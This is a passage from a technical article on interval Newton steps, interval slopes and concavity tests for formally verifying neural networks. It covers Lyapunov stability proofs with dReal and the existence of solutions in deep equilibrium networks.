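| 3 | Width about 5 × 10⁻⁸ | [−0.080, 0.0014] |
| 4 | | [−0.0019, 0.0014] |

For k = 1, the first step also proves that the box contains exactly one stationary point, because the new box lies strictly inside the old one. For k = 10, the program cannot prove this until the fifth step.

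The rounded part of the graph is only about 1/k wide. Until the box is about that narrow, it contains both places where the derivative changes very quickly and places where it hardly changes, and the interval Newton step has to allow for both. As k grows, the upper end after the first step approaches 0.25, so the step removes only half of the box, the same as bisecting it and discarding one half. Convergence becomes rapid only after enough such steps. Large weights in a tanh network have the same effect, since k multiplies the neuron's input.

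For |x| itself, a careless program can delete the minimum. Standard software for differentiating networks returns a second derivative of zero on both sides of the kink. The Newton equation is then 1 + 0·(y − 0.25) = 0, which has no solution, so the program would delete the box as containing no stationary point. A valid enclosure of the second derivative must be [0, ∞) to account for the jump in the first derivative. With this enclosure, Newton keeps [−0.5, 0.25].

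### What slopes recover

Slopes measured from a fixed point are often much more informative near a kink than derivatives are. For a function F of several variables, a slope from a point c to a point x is any matrix A with F(x) − F(c) = A(x − c). *Twin Estimates for Slopes*, a set of slides on interval slopes, credits the concept to Alefeld (1980) and to Krawczyk and Neumaier (1985).

Programs can compute slopes one operation at a time, much as they compute derivatives. Muñoz and Kearfott, in *Slope Intervals, Generalized Gradients, Semigradients, Slant Derivatives, and Csets*, compared several substitutes for the derivative and considered slopes the only one with a clear method for automatic computation. Verifiers can now also enclose the Clarke Jacobian automatically.

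*An Optimized Interval Slope Arithmetic and its Application* uses special formulas for convex functions, and relu is convex. The slope of a convex function from a fixed point c never decreases as the other point moves to the right, so the slopes from c to the two ends of an interval bound all the others. On [−0.5, 1] with c = 0.25, the slopes of relu(x) lie in [⅓, 1] and those of relu(−x) lie in [−⅔, 0]. Since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), adding these bounds shows that the slopes of |x| lie in [−⅓, 1], which is narrower than the derivative's range of [−1, 1].

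As in the earlier example of |x| on [−1, 2], the narrower interval lets the linear method remove more of the box. According to the review of *A nonsmooth global optimization technique using slopes* (1999), such a cut can remove a large part of a box.

Slopes of the derivative also improve the Newton step. When the derivative is tanh(10x), its exact slopes from 0.25 lie in about [0.018, 5.01], while the second derivative reaches 10. Using slopes lowers the upper end of the new box from 0.151 to 0.25 − 0.9866/5.01 ≈ 0.053.

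Even for |x|, whose derivative jumps from −1 to 1, the slopes of the derivative measured from 0.25 are finite: 0 to points right of the kink and at most 2/0.25 = 8 to points left of it. The Newton step computes 0.25 − 1/[0, 8] and keeps [−0.5, 0.125]. Bisection would remove only the part of the box to the right of the centre, while Newton also removes half the distance from the centre to the kink. Each further step leaves between a quarter and a half of the box. This is faster than bisection, but the number of correct digits no longer doubles at each step. If the centre is exactly on the kink, no finite slope exists and the program has to choose another point.

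### Boundaries, matrices and fixed thresholds

Even on a smooth network, interval Newton helps only if the verifier needs to locate a stationary point, and the minimum of a margin function is often on the boundary of the input box instead. To find a minimum on the boundary with Newton, the verifier would have to search each face separately, with some inputs fixed at an end of their range. Each input can be at its lower end, at its upper end or free, so a box with n inputs gives 3ⁿ cases, or 243 for five inputs. Most of the work would be on faces that output bounds could eliminate.

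The size of the Hessian rules out interval Newton on image networks but not on small controllers. With 784 inputs, the Hessian has 307,720 distinct entries. In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron contributes to each entry, so computing the matrix takes about 390 times as many multiplications as passing one input through that layer. With five inputs, the factor is only 3. The concavity test needs only the diagonal, which for one hidden layer takes about as many multiplications as the layer itself, because the program can square the weights in advance.

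With a fixed threshold, the search often ends before interval Newton would start to save work. For example, the margin 0.1 + ln cosh x on [−0.5, 1] has a minimum of 0.1 and the same derivative, tanh x, as the smooth |x| with k = 1. A program that uses mean value lower bounds and the monotonicity test proves this margin positive after halving the box around the minimum twice. This takes five boxes, and the one containing the minimum is still 0.375 wide. One Newton step would have produced a box of about the same width.

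If the minimum is 0.001, the same program needs five halvings, but two Newton steps give a box narrow enough for the proof. The required width is roughly proportional to the square root of the minimum, so making the minimum a hundred times smaller adds three or four halvings. With several inputs, many boxes around the minimum may need splitting, so Newton could save much more work.

### Stability proofs and dReal

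Proofs that a controller is stable meet several of these conditions. The system has few state variables, the networks are often smooth, and the difficult point is an interior stationary point where the margin is exactly zero.

The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a function V of the system's state that is zero at the desired resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path the system can take. A verifier must prove that V's rate of change along these paths, V̇, is negative everywhere except at the resting point, where it is zero. Researchers often train a network to be V and verify it with dReal, a solver that decides formulas about real numbers by shrinking and splitting boxes with interval arithmetic.

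dReal has difficulty near the resting point. It treats a condition as possibly violated if a small relaxation, δ, would allow a violation. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) uses dReal because, in return, verification is guaranteed to succeed whenever even the relaxed violation is impossible. But, as *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) explains, a condition that holds with equality at the origin always admits a relaxed violation there, however small δ is.

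A system with one state variable shows that this is also a problem of interval bounds. Let ẋ = −x + x² and V = x². Then V̇ = −2x² + 2x³. On a box [−h, h], term-by-term evaluation gives an upper bound of 2h³, which is positive for every h > 0, so bisection never proves the condition on a box with the origin in its interior.

The second derivative of V̇ settles this case. It is −4 + 12x, which lies in [−7.6, −0.4] on [−0.3, 0.3], so V̇ is strictly concave there. Since V̇ and its slope are both zero at the origin, V̇ is negative everywhere else in the box. Hansen's concavity test uses the same condition to show where a minimum cannot be, but here it proves the property. With several state variables, checking the diagonal of the Hessian is not enough, and the program has to prove that V̇ curves downwards in every direction.

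Published methods handle the neighbourhood of the origin in other ways. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal outside a small ball and proves stability inside the ball with a separate quadratic Lyapunov function. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) also uses a quadratic function near the origin, but applies the mean value theorem to the condition before passing it to dReal. This avoids false counterexamples and leaves no ball around the origin unverified. In the one-variable example, factoring V̇ as x²(−2 + 2x) has a similar effect, because the bracketed factor is clearly negative near zero.

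*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses higher derivatives in the verifier. V̇ already contains the network's gradient, so a Taylor bound that uses the curvature of V̇ requires third derivatives of V. Wei and colleagues bound the second and third derivatives of networks whose steepness is limited by design, and use these bounds in a branch and bound program that processes many boxes at once on a GPU. They report much shorter verification times and test the approach on six systems, including a two-dimensional quadrotor and a robot arm. The systems are subject to disturbances, so V has to decrease only outside a ball around the origin. This excludes the origin itself, where the condition would hold with equality.

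Wei and colleagues write that dReal, by contrast, uses only bounds on function values. If so, it has no counterpart to Hansen's derivative tests. It also scales poorly with network size. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) compares dReal with CROWN-style linear bounds on the same tanh networks, which represent barrier functions used to prove that a controlled system never enters an unsafe region. Linear bounds were substantially faster and could handle much larger networks.

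### Newton tests for networks defined by an equation

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no neural network verifier that applies interval Newton or Krawczyk's test to a network's gradient. Neither Gründler and colleagues nor Entesari and Fazlyab mention one when discussing related work. In programs that solve equations by splitting boxes, such tests remain the most common way to check that a box contains exactly one solution, according to *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026).

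A more natural use would be implicit networks, also known as deep equilibrium networks. Instead of passing an input through a fixed number of layers, they define their hidden state h as the solution of an equation such as

h = tanh(Wh + Uu + c),

where u is the input. A verifier first has to know that a solution exists and which one the network uses. This is the kind of question that interval Newton was designed to answer.

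Existing methods mostly rely on contraction. If applying the right-hand side always brings two states closer, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to prove that the network and its interval version each have a unique solution. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (2022) obtains bounds on the output over a box in about the time of two ordinary evaluations. A Newton step would need the equation's Jacobian and an approximate inverse of it, so it would take longer for large hidden states.

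Interval Newton can, however, verify solutions where contraction fails. The equation h = tanh(2h) has three solutions, one of them at 0. The slope of the right-hand side there is 2, so nearby states move apart under iteration. Applying interval Newton to h − tanh(2h) = 0 on [−0.1, 0.2] gives about [−0.020, 0.0004], which lies strictly inside the original interval. This proves that the original interval contains exactly one solution.

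*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) comes closest to this approach. Its method starts from a known solution for one input and follows it as the input changes gradually. At each step, bounds on the derivatives and on the inverse of the equation's Jacobian ensure that the program stays on the same branch of solutions. A Newton existence test needs similar information. When a network has several solutions, following one branch also specifies which solution is the output.

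The method can pass through a fold, where two branches meet and disappear. No contraction proof can work there, and an ordinary Newton test would also fail because the Jacobian with respect to h is singular. Borisevich follows the solution curve by arc length, treating the input as another unknown. He guarantees a running time polynomial in the problem size and the number of correct digits, but only if bounds on the curve's length and shape are available. His method follows a single path of inputs, so verifying a property for every input in a box would require a further step.
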